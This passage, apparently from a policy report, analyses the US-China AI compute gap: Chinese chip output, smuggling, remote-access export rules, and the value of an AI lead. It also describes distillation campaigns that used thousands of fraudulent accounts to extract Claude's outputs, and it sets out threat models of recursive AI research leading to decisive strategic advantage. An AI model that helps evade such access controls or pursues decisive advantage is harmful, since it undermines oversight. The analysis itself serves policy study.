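| McGuire, high case | 2027 | 4 million | 2% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese HBM only | 2028 | not given | about 1% |
| Epoch AI, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | 2028 | not given | about 11% |

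Feith's figures imply even less, between 1 and 2.3 per cent for 2026. The highest estimate is Epoch AI's for 2030, which assumes that China greatly expands its memory industry by then and devotes 30 per cent of it to HBM. In that case, Huawei could produce the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year, up from 880,000 in 2026. That would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia should be making in 2028.

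Huawei's share stays low even as its factories grow because Nvidia has more memory and also gets more computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei relies only on Chinese memory, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 and gets 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a combined advantage of nearly 200 times. By 2028 the memory gap shrinks to 11 times, but Nvidia's better chips widen the per-gigabyte gap to 9 times, so the combined advantage is still about 100 times. More memory helps Huawei less and less unless its chips also improve.

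All these estimates could be too low if SMIC or CXMT has capacity that outsiders can't see. Huawei also showed a faster version of its roadmap in September 2026 (Somala and Bye, 2026, *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*). Still, an error of a factor of two or three would not change the comparison much. Other Chinese companies add perhaps a quarter to Huawei's total, but the comparison also leaves out Google's and Amazon's AI chips.

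If the United States had 25 times China's compute, the same formula would put its lead at 14 to 19 months, compared with eight to ten months at the actual ratio of 6. Imported, smuggled and rented chips supply most of the difference in compute, so these chips, rather than China's own factories, keep its models close.

### Horinger

Satellite photographs of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia provide a check on these numbers. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in the photographs. The number and size of the units limit how much heat a building can shed, and therefore how much power its computers can draw. Four buildings had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of equipment, and three of them seemed to be running, based on moving fans and a plume of vapour.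 From Huawei's sales at the time each building opened, Cottier and Bye inferred that the site held about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older chips.

Together they equal about 81,000 H100s (range 36,000 to 141,000). That is about 7 per cent of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Only two other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. They inferred the number of chips from sales without observing them, so the total is rough, but even the top of the range is only about an eighth of Colossus 2.

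Horinger, the flagship of Chinese self-reliance, also runs largely on foreign parts that export controls were supposed to keep out. TSMC reportedly made many of the processors in the 910C, which Huawei obtained through a front company, and a teardown found Korean memory beside them. The next generation has to do without most of these parts.

### Electricity, engineers and factories

If the three running buildings draw equal shares of the power, Horinger uses about 2.6 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.7 kilowatts for a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. China can supply the extra power. In 2024 it added about 430 gigawatts of generating capacity, about eight times as much as the United States, although more than half of China's new capacity was solar, which produces nothing at night.

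In August 2026 the energy company Envision opened a data centre campus at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) presents the campus as proof of China's institutional advantages. Filling it with chips as inefficient as Horinger's would take nearly all the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026. Cheap electricity makes inefficient chips practical to run, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips. If SMIC and CXMT solve their manufacturing problems, China could put new chips to work faster than the United States, where electricity supply may again be the limit by then.

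China also has a large technical workforce. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology projected in 2021 that Chinese universities would award about 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 at American universities. Another of its studies found that in the 2010s a new chip factory took about two and a half years to build in the United States and less than two in China. Thousands of engineers work on the EUV project alone, according to Reuters, and a team of about 100 recent graduates works solely on taking apart and rebuilding lithography parts while cameras film their desks. This is an attempt to gain, through sheer effort, the tacit knowledge that stolen plans leave out.

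Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot publish open models that anyone can adapt, so outsiders do part of the development with their own chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared official releases with versions that other developers had retrained for particular tasks. In every size class, the best retrained versions matched or beat the originals on standard tests. The gain was largest for small models, so outside development is less of a substitute for chips at the frontier.

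### Where subsidies work and where they waste money

Shipbuilding is the best-measured case of Chinese state-backed catch-up. In *China's Industrial Policy: An Empirical Evaluation* (2019), the economists Panle Jia Barwick, Myrto Kalouptsidi and Nahim Bin Zahur estimated that China gave its shipyards support worth about $90 billion between 2006 and 2013. Investment more than doubled and China's share of the world market rose by over 40 per cent, mostly at the expense of Japan and South Korea. The policy succeeded in gaining market share but was a poor investment, because the extra profits of Chinese yards were much smaller than the subsidies. Subsidies for new companies were the most wasteful, since they produced many small, inefficient yards, many of which stood idle when demand fell after 2008. Support for production and investment was easier to justify, and the state would have got more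 for its money by backing the more productive yards.

The chip industry has repeated some of this. In Wuhan, a company called Hongxin promised a factory worth 128 billion yuan and closed in 2021 without producing a chip. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained the head of the Big Fund. The OECD calculated that government support exceeded 30 per cent of revenue at two Chinese chip companies, SMIC and Tsinghua Unigroup, between 2014 and 2018. Unigroup went bankrupt in 2021, while SMIC is profitable and now has record revenue. The YMTC memory factories that Unigroup had founded survived its bankruptcy and became a serious competitor in flash memory.

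Beijing may not mind the waste. A shipyard that loses money is a bad investment, but a government that fears losing its chip supply will fund a factory that loses money every year. It can't buy coordination as easily. Fifteen designers of AI chips now compete for one foundry's best production lines, which closely resembles the crowding in shipbuilding. Several rival groups are working on lithography, and senior Chinese chip executives have publicly complained that this fragmentation undermines the search for an alternative to ASML.

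Chinese shipyards could buy engines, steel and designs on the open market, so more money reliably meant more ships. Advanced chips also differ from ships, and from solar panels, because nobody will sell China the best chipmaking machines, and this difference from ships matters for premise 3.

### Whether American controls speed up Chinese self-reliance

Critics of the export controls, including Nvidia, argue that the controls have helped Chinese chipmakers in a way no subsidy could, by handing them their home market. The timing only partly supports this. American pressure did not set China's goal, since the Big Fund and Made in China 2025 came several years before the controls of October 2022, but it probably made the effort more urgent. The drive to recruit foreign chip experts and the EUV project both began in 2019, a year after the United States started pressing the Dutch to block EUV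 sales, and the largest round of the Big Fund came in 2024.

The change in what Chinese companies buy is stronger evidence. Chipmakers that once refused Chinese tools now use them for etching, deposition and cleaning, and the toolmakers' sales have risen sharply. DeepSeek, which trained its best-known models on Nvidia chips, plans to put at least 160,000 Ascend 950s in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). By Epoch AI's estimate, that is half of the Ascend 950s Huawei will make in 2026. Ma, writing in the state-run *Global Times*, quotes industry observers who say the switch to domestic chips is irreversible whether or not the controls stay, which is what Beijing would like Washington to conclude.

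Jin and colleagues looked for the same effect in software. They counted how often developers copied open language-model projects to modify them, before and after major American policy announcements. The weekly number of copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States, and the difference was widest around export controls. After 2022, Chinese researchers also turned more towards methods that save computing power. This evidence is suggestive, but it shows only a correlation. Chinese interest in language models was already rising fast, and both governments had encouraged open-source AI before the controls began.

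The counterargument is that demand cannot replace missing tools. SMIC already has more demand for advanced chips than it can meet. McGuire adds that Huawei's newest chip has weaker specifications than its predecessor, which is hard to explain if the controls are helping China's chipmakers. People inside the EUV project told Reuters that export restrictions had slowed China's progress for years and limited Huawei's production.

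Both sides are right about different parts of the industry. Where Chinese firms already had a usable product, as in etching and cleaning, guaranteed customers helped them improve it. In lithography and HBM they had almost nothing to sell, so guaranteed demand gave them little chance to learn.

In the model of leaders and followers, controls lower the imitation rate *f*, but if the critics are right they also raise *h*, the follower's own rate of progress. The lead time depends on (*g* − *h*)/*f*, where *g* is the leader's rate of progress. With *g* = 2, *f* = 1 and a follower that only copies (*h* = 0), this ratio is 2. If controls halve *f* to 0.5, the follower has to raise *h* to 1, half the leader's rate, to bring the ratio back to 2. There is no sign yet of a jump that large in advanced chips.

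The extra effort could still produce results later. If the AI Futures Project's dates are about right, China will be mass-producing its own 7-nanometre DUV machines by the mid-2030s, and the controls will then do much less to limit how many chips it can make. That outcome is easy to accept for someone who expects AI to settle the contest before 2030. It is much harder to accept for someone who expects the rivalry to last for decades, because the United States would have delayed China by some years while helping to create a stronger competitor.

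## Export controls and the ways around them

ChinaTalk's middle estimate is that chips made in China supply only about a third of the compute that Chinese developers can use. Legal imports and smuggled chips supply about a sixth each, and chips rented abroad supply just over a third. Premise 4 is that Washington can close off these foreign supplies. Washington also has to keep Chinese companies away from foreign foundries and chipmaking tools, and stop them from training their models on American models' answers.

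### Licensed sales

Licensed sales are the easiest to control because the exporter must apply before selling. Under the January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), officials review each application to sell H200 chips to China. The licences reportedly allow each customer up to 75,000 chips, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and the US government takes a quarter of the revenue.

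The H200 is a much bigger concession than the H20 was. The Institute for Progress (IFP) in Washington calculated that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20 and better than anything Chinese companies can make. IFP also found that labs have used each generation of chips for frontier training for roughly four years. At that rate, labs would use the H200, released in late 2024, until about 2028.

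If ten Chinese companies each bought their full allowance, they would have 750,000 more H100-equivalents, and the compute ratio would fall from 6 to just under 5. Nvidia had made 250,000 H200s for China by March 2026, according to IFP, but Beijing's own approval requirement held up purchases. Either government can therefore limit or stop these sales.

### Smuggling

A smuggler usually needs a buyer in a third country who can order servers openly and send them on. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with ties to the server maker Super Micro. They allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers, and that the group forwarded many of them to China and set up thousands of dummy servers to satisfy inspectors. The prosecutors did not charge Super Micro.

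*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the highest recent estimate of the trade, putting the restricted Nvidia chips that have ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Older Nvidia chips need about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent and the newer Blackwell racks about 0.7, so 1.5 gigawatts would run between 1.1 and 2.1 million H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's middle estimate for smuggled chips was 0.46 million. Using the SemiAnalysis figure in ChinaTalk's count, with the American total unchanged, would lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute from 6 to between 3.8 and 4.9, which would help explain why Kimi K3 came so close to the American frontier.

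Part of the evidence is in public trade statistics. Taiwan records the country it ships a server to, while China records the country where the server was made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia therefore appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan, but not in Taiwan's figures as an export to China. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports to China.

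That mismatch shows only that servers reach China through other countries. They could be ordinary servers, which China may buy freely and which fall under the same customs code. The prices are better evidence that the servers contain restricted chips. Servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average in 2026, which is what a server with eight top AI chips costs. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy about 220,000 chips. The estimate relies on average prices, not inspections of the servers, and outsiders can check only part of it because SemiAnalysis sells the more detailed data behind it.

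Amodei argued in 2025 that a $10 billion smuggling trade would be hard to hide. If SemiAnalysis is right, the trade did show up in published statistics, but it went on anyway. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, this is partly because American enforcers can't track chips at scale and buyers can work through subsidiaries and intermediaries.

One proposal before the Senate would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after export. A chip could show roughly where it is by answering a signal from a server whose location is known. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, because networks are often slow for reasons unrelated to distance. But a chip that is supposed to be in Singapore and never answers a nearby server quickly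 would be worth inspecting in person.

### Megaspeed

Slow enforcement is clearest in the case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and rented computing power in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers. This was generally legal at the time, but American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China itself, which would have been illegal.

ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) gives the government's timeline. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected Megaspeed's sites with Singapore's police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Singapore has confirmed that it investigated possible false declarations about servers that went through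 Singapore to Malaysia.

Yet Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List until 23 November 2026, together with six other Southeast Asian entities. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, relays reports that the department had paused its investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS, and had held up the listing for months although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted it. President Trump suggested another reason, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, foreign policy caused the delay, and more inspectors would not have shortened it.

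Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and returned by early December. He told House lawmakers it was his "firm belief" that Nvidia had not broken American law (Combs 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang delivers opening statement at first US congressional hearing*). He also denied giving the former Megaspeed executive confidential information (CBS News, *Read Jensen Huang's opening statement from his closed-door congressional hearing*). The two departments have said only that criminal conduct related to Megaspeed "may have occurred".

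### Remote access

A Chinese lab that wants to rent chips signs a contract with a data centre abroad, for example in the Malaysian state of Johor. It sends its code and data over the network and gets back a trained model. The chips never enter China, and they can be better than any that Chinese companies are allowed to buy. The United States bans sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to Chinese customers and caps their H200 purchases, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could rent as many Blackwells as they could find.

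That was possible because American export law covers the movement of items. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*, therefore calls the Malaysian route "legal by design". He argues that most of what critics now blame on Nvidia was a system the US government chose.

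Rented chips are the least certain part of ChinaTalk's count. The US government was also short of information. BIS began mapping how Chinese firms rent Nvidia chips overseas only after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Stanciuc (2026) reported in August in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*.

Renting does give the United States one advantage, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer, while nobody can recall a chip that is already in China. The argument for allowing supervised rentals rests on this difference.

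### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its new rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. This is an unusual admission, because BIS has its own rule-writers. The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", following an executive order.

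The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) makes three main changes. Most importantly, anyone who exports advanced AI chips, or passes them on abroad, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China or Russia.

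"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total is about 15,800. The threshold equals about 760 H100s, or about 220 of the newer B300s, which fill three racks.

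A lab with 760 H100s could still complete a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which is somewhat larger than the one behind DeepSeek's R1. At a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for each chip, the run would take about seven and a half months, which is too slow to be attractive in such a fast-moving competition. To stop labs from combining many small rentals, the rule adds up data centres that are networked to work as a unit. Serving customers (inference) is easier to spread over unconnected sites than training is, so the threshold should hinder training more.

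According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, two features make the data-centre provision broad. It applies to later changes of use, so a data centre that bought its chips for local customers needs a licence before it turns them over to a large Chinese tenant. It also has no exemption for foreign-made servers with little American content. But it does exempt "commercial recommender systems", which choose which videos or products to show people and which BIS considers harmless. The same chips can train a language model, so an inspector would have to know both who the tenant is and what it is running.

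The second change requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports. Microsoft can therefore keep equipping its own data centres in Malaysia, but a Malaysian competitor needs permission. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the American control system. The third change concerns foundries. The rule also formally repeals Biden's AI Diffusion Rule.

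Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January. BIS will consider applications case by case, without a presumption of denial, so the rule lets Washington control Chinese renting without fixing how much to allow. Morrison Foerster also warns that the text contains "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier rentals were legal, which may end up in court.

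The first effects went further than the rule requires. Nanos and colleagues cite Korean reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Super Micro reportedly told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order. Data centres with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had suspended loans. Some of the harm falls on honest Malaysian and Indonesian firms, and it may push some of them towards Huawei.

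Two large gaps remain. The new licence requirement applies to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad. According to SemiAnalysis, a Chinese company can still legally build a data centre in America and use it from China. The requirement also depends on who the customer is, not on whose model the data centre runs. *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) points out that data centres abroad with American chips help Chinese models spread. A Brazilian company that runs Kimi K3 for Brazilian customers gives Moonshot no computing power for training, but it helps Moonshot win users.

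### Foreign foundries

A Chinese company can also get good chips by designing them itself and having a better foundry make them. TSMC is barred from making advanced AI chips for Huawei, but it can be deceived about who the customer is. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend chips, ordered through a front company. That would be enough for about a million Ascend 910Cs, or nearly 800,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the total ChinaTalk counts as made in China.

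BIS responded in January 2025 by reversing the burden of proof. A foundry now has to presume that any advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless it has good evidence otherwise. For instance, the designer may be on an approved list, or an approved packaging company may certify that the finished chip has too few transistors to count as a powerful AI chip. Packaging companies see the finished chip, so they are harder to fool with paperwork.

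The November rule removes some of these options for designers in countries that need a licence for AI chips. The Korean trade newspaper ETNews reported that the rule sharply cuts back the "fast track" through approved packaging companies, and is meant to stop Chinese firms from ordering through shell companies in third countries. It expects Samsung's foundry and Korean packaging firms to lose business. This loophole is among the easier ones to narrow, because few foundries can make these chips and all of them depend on American tools.

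### Chipmaking tools

Chipmaking tools matter more than their price suggests, because each one helps produce chips for years. Export controls ban the sale of some tools to anyone in China, and of many others only to advanced factories or named companies. A factory that makes both older and advanced chips can buy a tool for the older chips and use it for the advanced ones. Companies can also buy tools through shell firms, or import parts and assemble the tools in China.

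In February 2026 the American chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments it had sent to SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary. The penalty was about twice the value of the goods, enough to matter to a large company. But the shipments dated from 2021 and 2022, so SMIC had already had years to use the machines.

The largest flow, of chipmaking tools, is legal, and the MATCH Act targets it through the Netherlands and Japan. This is the only channel the United States can't restrict mostly on its own, and restrictions on it are the slowest to show results. Cutting off a Chinese lab's access to rented chips hurts it within weeks. A ban on tools takes a year or more to affect chip production, but the effect then lasts.

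### Distillation

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, does not require importing chips. In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed three distillation campaigns against Claude and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the labs got access through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. The requests focused on reasoning, programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

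Anthropic attributed about 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. If MiniMax's exchanges yielded 100 billion tokens, they averaged about 7,700 tokens each. At that length, Moonshot would have collected about 26 billion tokens and DeepSeek just over 1 billion. About 4 billion were enough to pass on much of R1's ability to a smaller model, so the MiniMax and Moonshot campaigns could have made a real difference, while DeepSeek's was probably too small to do more than improve particular skills. The exchange counts come from the records of Anthropic, which competes with all three labs. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in the same month.

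American companies have closed accounts, trained software to recognise suspicious patterns of requests and started warning each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Several also show users only a summary of a model's reasoning, because the full reasoning is the most useful part to copy. In April 2026 the White House science office told federal agencies that Chinese companies were distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share information with the labs. The accusations against six Chinese companies followed in September.

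These measures make distillation more expensive but don't stop it. A lab has to sell access to its model to earn money, and a distiller's questions can look like those of any heavy user. The copying also can't be undone, because once a lab publishes a distilled model with open weights, every other lab can learn from it without using Claude.

Tougher rules would catch many people doing nothing wrong. In 2023 researchers at Stanford University trained a small model called Alpaca on 52,000 answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600, and hundreds of academic projects have since used the same method. A law against training on a model's outputs would make such research risky. Testing organisations send thousands of similar questions to measure whether a model is safe, and this looks much like distillation to an automated filter. Strict identity checks would mostly burden students, small companies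 and foreign scientists, while a well-funded lab could pay a reseller to get around them. They would also shut out Chinese safety researchers, with whom Anthropic wants more contact. A rule limited to fraud and very large volumes would avoid most of this harm, though it would miss anyone who distilled a model slowly through legitimate accounts.

In the leader-follower model, distillation raises the imitation rate directly, and this is where denial is weakest.

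### The case for selling

Huang and others who want to sell chips to China argue that the revenue could pay for research and keep Nvidia ahead. Huang has put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. Their larger argument is that sales keep Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for Nvidia's system, and moving it elsewhere is slow and expensive. As long as they stay, Washington can threaten to cut them off, but it loses that leverage once it does so. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* describes the sale of H200s as a bet on this sort of leverage.

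Selling Nvidia chips to China could also slow Huawei. When Alibaba buys Nvidia chips, Huawei loses the orders and the fault reports that would have helped it improve its software. Licensed chips are also easier to monitor than smuggled ones because their owners are known.

The best reply is that Huawei already sells everything it can make. Its output is limited by SMIC's manufacturing capacity and the supply of memory, not by demand, so for now an imported chip adds to China's compute without replacing a Huawei chip. Feith expects Nvidia's best chips to be up to 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, which would leave China with no comparable chip of its own for imports to displace.

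China's dependence on American chips also gives the US only limited leverage. Chips keep working for years after they are sold, so a cut-off would stop growth but leave existing data centres running. Beijing understands the risk and has been limiting purchases to avoid it, so the leverage is unlikely to last long.

The revenue argument for selling chips to China depends on sales large enough to shrink the US compute lead. At about $30,000 a chip, $50 billion a year would buy nearly 1.7 million H200s, and one year of such sales would cut the US-China compute ratio from 6 to less than 4. Sales small enough to be harmless would bring in little money or leverage. And while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell them to American customers instead.

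Nvidia designed a stronger chip, the B30A, for the Chinese market. In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported to China or smuggled there. If Washington approved the B30A for export, the ratio would fall below 4. These ratios count only chips acquired in one year, so they change much more than the ratio of all the chips each country has.

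ICLE's *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* describes the dispute as a disagreement about timelines, and that seems right. While Huawei is short of factories and memory, selling chips to China mainly makes China stronger. If Huawei later has chips to spare, American sales could take customers from it, and the argument for selling will be much better than it is in 2026.

### Rhodium's scenarios for 2030

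Rhodium Group compared the two policies by projecting, for each year to 2030, the ratio of computing power installed in the United States to all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In its deal-making scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. In its strict scenario, Washington enforces the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Rhodium modelled each scenario with both slow and fast growth in Chinese chip production.

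| US-China compute ratio in 2030 | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Deal-making** | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| **Strict enforcement** | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Export policy affects the ratio sooner than Chinese chip production does. In 2027 the ratio is 7 under deal-making and 12 under strict enforcement. By 2030 the growth of Chinese production matters at least as much as policy.

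Strict enforcement of export controls has the most effect when Chinese chip production stays weak. If production grows slowly, enforcement cuts China's compute from 20 per cent of the American total to 6 per cent; if it grows fast, the cut is from 33 per cent to 20 per cent. China loses about the same amount of compute in both cases, but that amount is 70 per cent of what it would have had under slow growth and only 40 per cent under fast growth.

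The formula for lead time, *L* = ln *R* / ln *G*, converts these ratios into months. If effective compute grows eight- to sixteenfold a year, strict enforcement adds five to seven months to the American lead when Chinese production is weak, and two to three months when it is strong. The total lead would be 12 to 16 months at a ratio of 17, and seven to nine months at a ratio of 5. Of the four cells, only the one with a ratio of 17 reaches Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months, and it reaches only the lower part of that range.

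The table assumes that Chinese production doesn't depend on American policy, which advocates of selling chips to China deny. If they are entirely right, strict controls cause Chinese production to grow fast and sales keep its growth slow. The choice is between the bottom right cell and the top left one, and both are 5 to 1. Selling would bring in revenue and might do better after 2030, but it would not produce a larger lead by 2030, and the lead would be smaller in the years before. This is a strong argument for enforcing the controls, provided enforcement works.

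Rhodium thinks either policy would first require ending smuggling and unregulated renting, so the table leaves out controls that are largely unenforced. It thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, in which Washington suffers the harms of confrontation without getting its full benefit and Beijing keeps building its own industry.

### Since the Shenzhen summit

The new rule took effect the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, and he did not withdraw it after the summit. Megaspeed's listing followed four days later. The H200 licences were still in place in early December, so Washington was restricting the chips Chinese companies rent while still allowing sales of somewhat older ones.

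Congress has not yet changed the law. The House has passed a bill by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, that would write control over remote access into statute, so a later administration could not simply repeal it. According to ABC News, senators are considering bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales to China, have Commerce track chips, and press allies to match American controls. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that both Republicans and Democrats complained about smuggling and remote access at the 3 December hearing. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, but support for tighter controls doesn't depend on which party is in charge.

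China's most powerful response would be to restrict rare earths again, as it did in October 2025. Two weeks after the rule came into force, Rhodium listed fear of such retaliation among the reasons Washington may hold back. BIS decides each application separately, so it can adjust to that fear without changing the rule. The first real test comes by 17 February, when data centres with large Chinese tenants need their licences.

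## What a lead would be worth

If the estimates so far are right, strict enforcement of the chip controls could lengthen the American lead by two to seven months by 2030. Premise 5 is that such extra time is worth a great deal. President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins. *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes this line as the most blatant description of the race.

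People who believe a lead is valuable may mean any of three things. A lead can give one country a temporary edge, letting it do things the other can't for some months. It can compound, because being ahead helps a country pull further ahead. Or it can become decisive, leaving the rival unable to catch up or resist. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this last kind a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough of an advantage to achieve "complete world domination". In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz complains that advocates of racing usually assume AI could provide such an advantage and rarely explain what the winner would do with it.

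### How AI research could feed on itself

A lead in AI could compound because models can help with AI research. A lab has its best model write code, run experiments and propose ideas, so it gets through more research each month. That research produces better methods, which make the next model more capable or let the same chips run more copies of it, and those copies do more research. The number of copies a lab can run depends on its chips, so a country with six times the compute could run about six times as many. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small lead could expand rapidly in this way. The leader could then interfere with its rivals' AI projects and build an economic, industrial and eventually military advantage.

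Part of this loop is already running. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (November 2026), AI agents at the leading companies write code, fix research infrastructure and run experiments, while people still set the priorities and judge the results. The best evidence on how much this helps comes from METR, a research group that tests AI models. A small METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, with access to data on its unreleased models, computing power and staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance probably accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up.

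The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the tests, and it falls to 1.4 times when METR includes other labs' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's team found most informative, to remove information that could help other AI developers (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

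Doubling the pace of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers' labour. If chips and methods each improve fourfold a year, effective compute grows sixteenfold. Doubling that pace means growing sixteenfold every six months, or 256-fold a year. If chips still improve only fourfold, methods have to improve 64-fold, which is three times as fast as before. Researchers also need chips for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, making methods improve three times as fast takes nine times as much labour.

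Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, does a similar calculation that allows for ideas getting harder to find, and gets roughly ten times as much. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic study. Anthropic's staff estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold. Such self-reports may be unreliable, because in a 2025 METR trial experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20 per cent faster when it had made them 19 per cent slower.

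### What could stop the loop

Whether the loop would sustain itself depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, express this as a single number, the returns to software research. Call it *r*, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. Each time software doubles in efficiency, the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and the next doubling takes

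2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes six months and *r* is 2, the next two take about four months and three months. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes six months. If *r* is one half, the next two take a year and two years, and the explosion fizzles out.

Nobody has measured *r* well. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculated in September that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He argued partly from the lack of any sign of runaway acceleration, and the METR study weakened that argument six weeks later. But Anthropic's supply of chips was still growing during the study, so a doubled pace of progress doesn't prove that the loop could keep going without more chips.

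Experiments and training runs also slow the loop. A lab with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running AI researchers and testing what those researchers propose, and a large training run can take months however skilled its designers are. These limits affect every lab, but they slow labs with few chips most. The more they matter, the weaker the loop is and the more the American advantage in chips counts. If they hardly matter, a Chinese lab could run a fast loop of its own on modest hardware.

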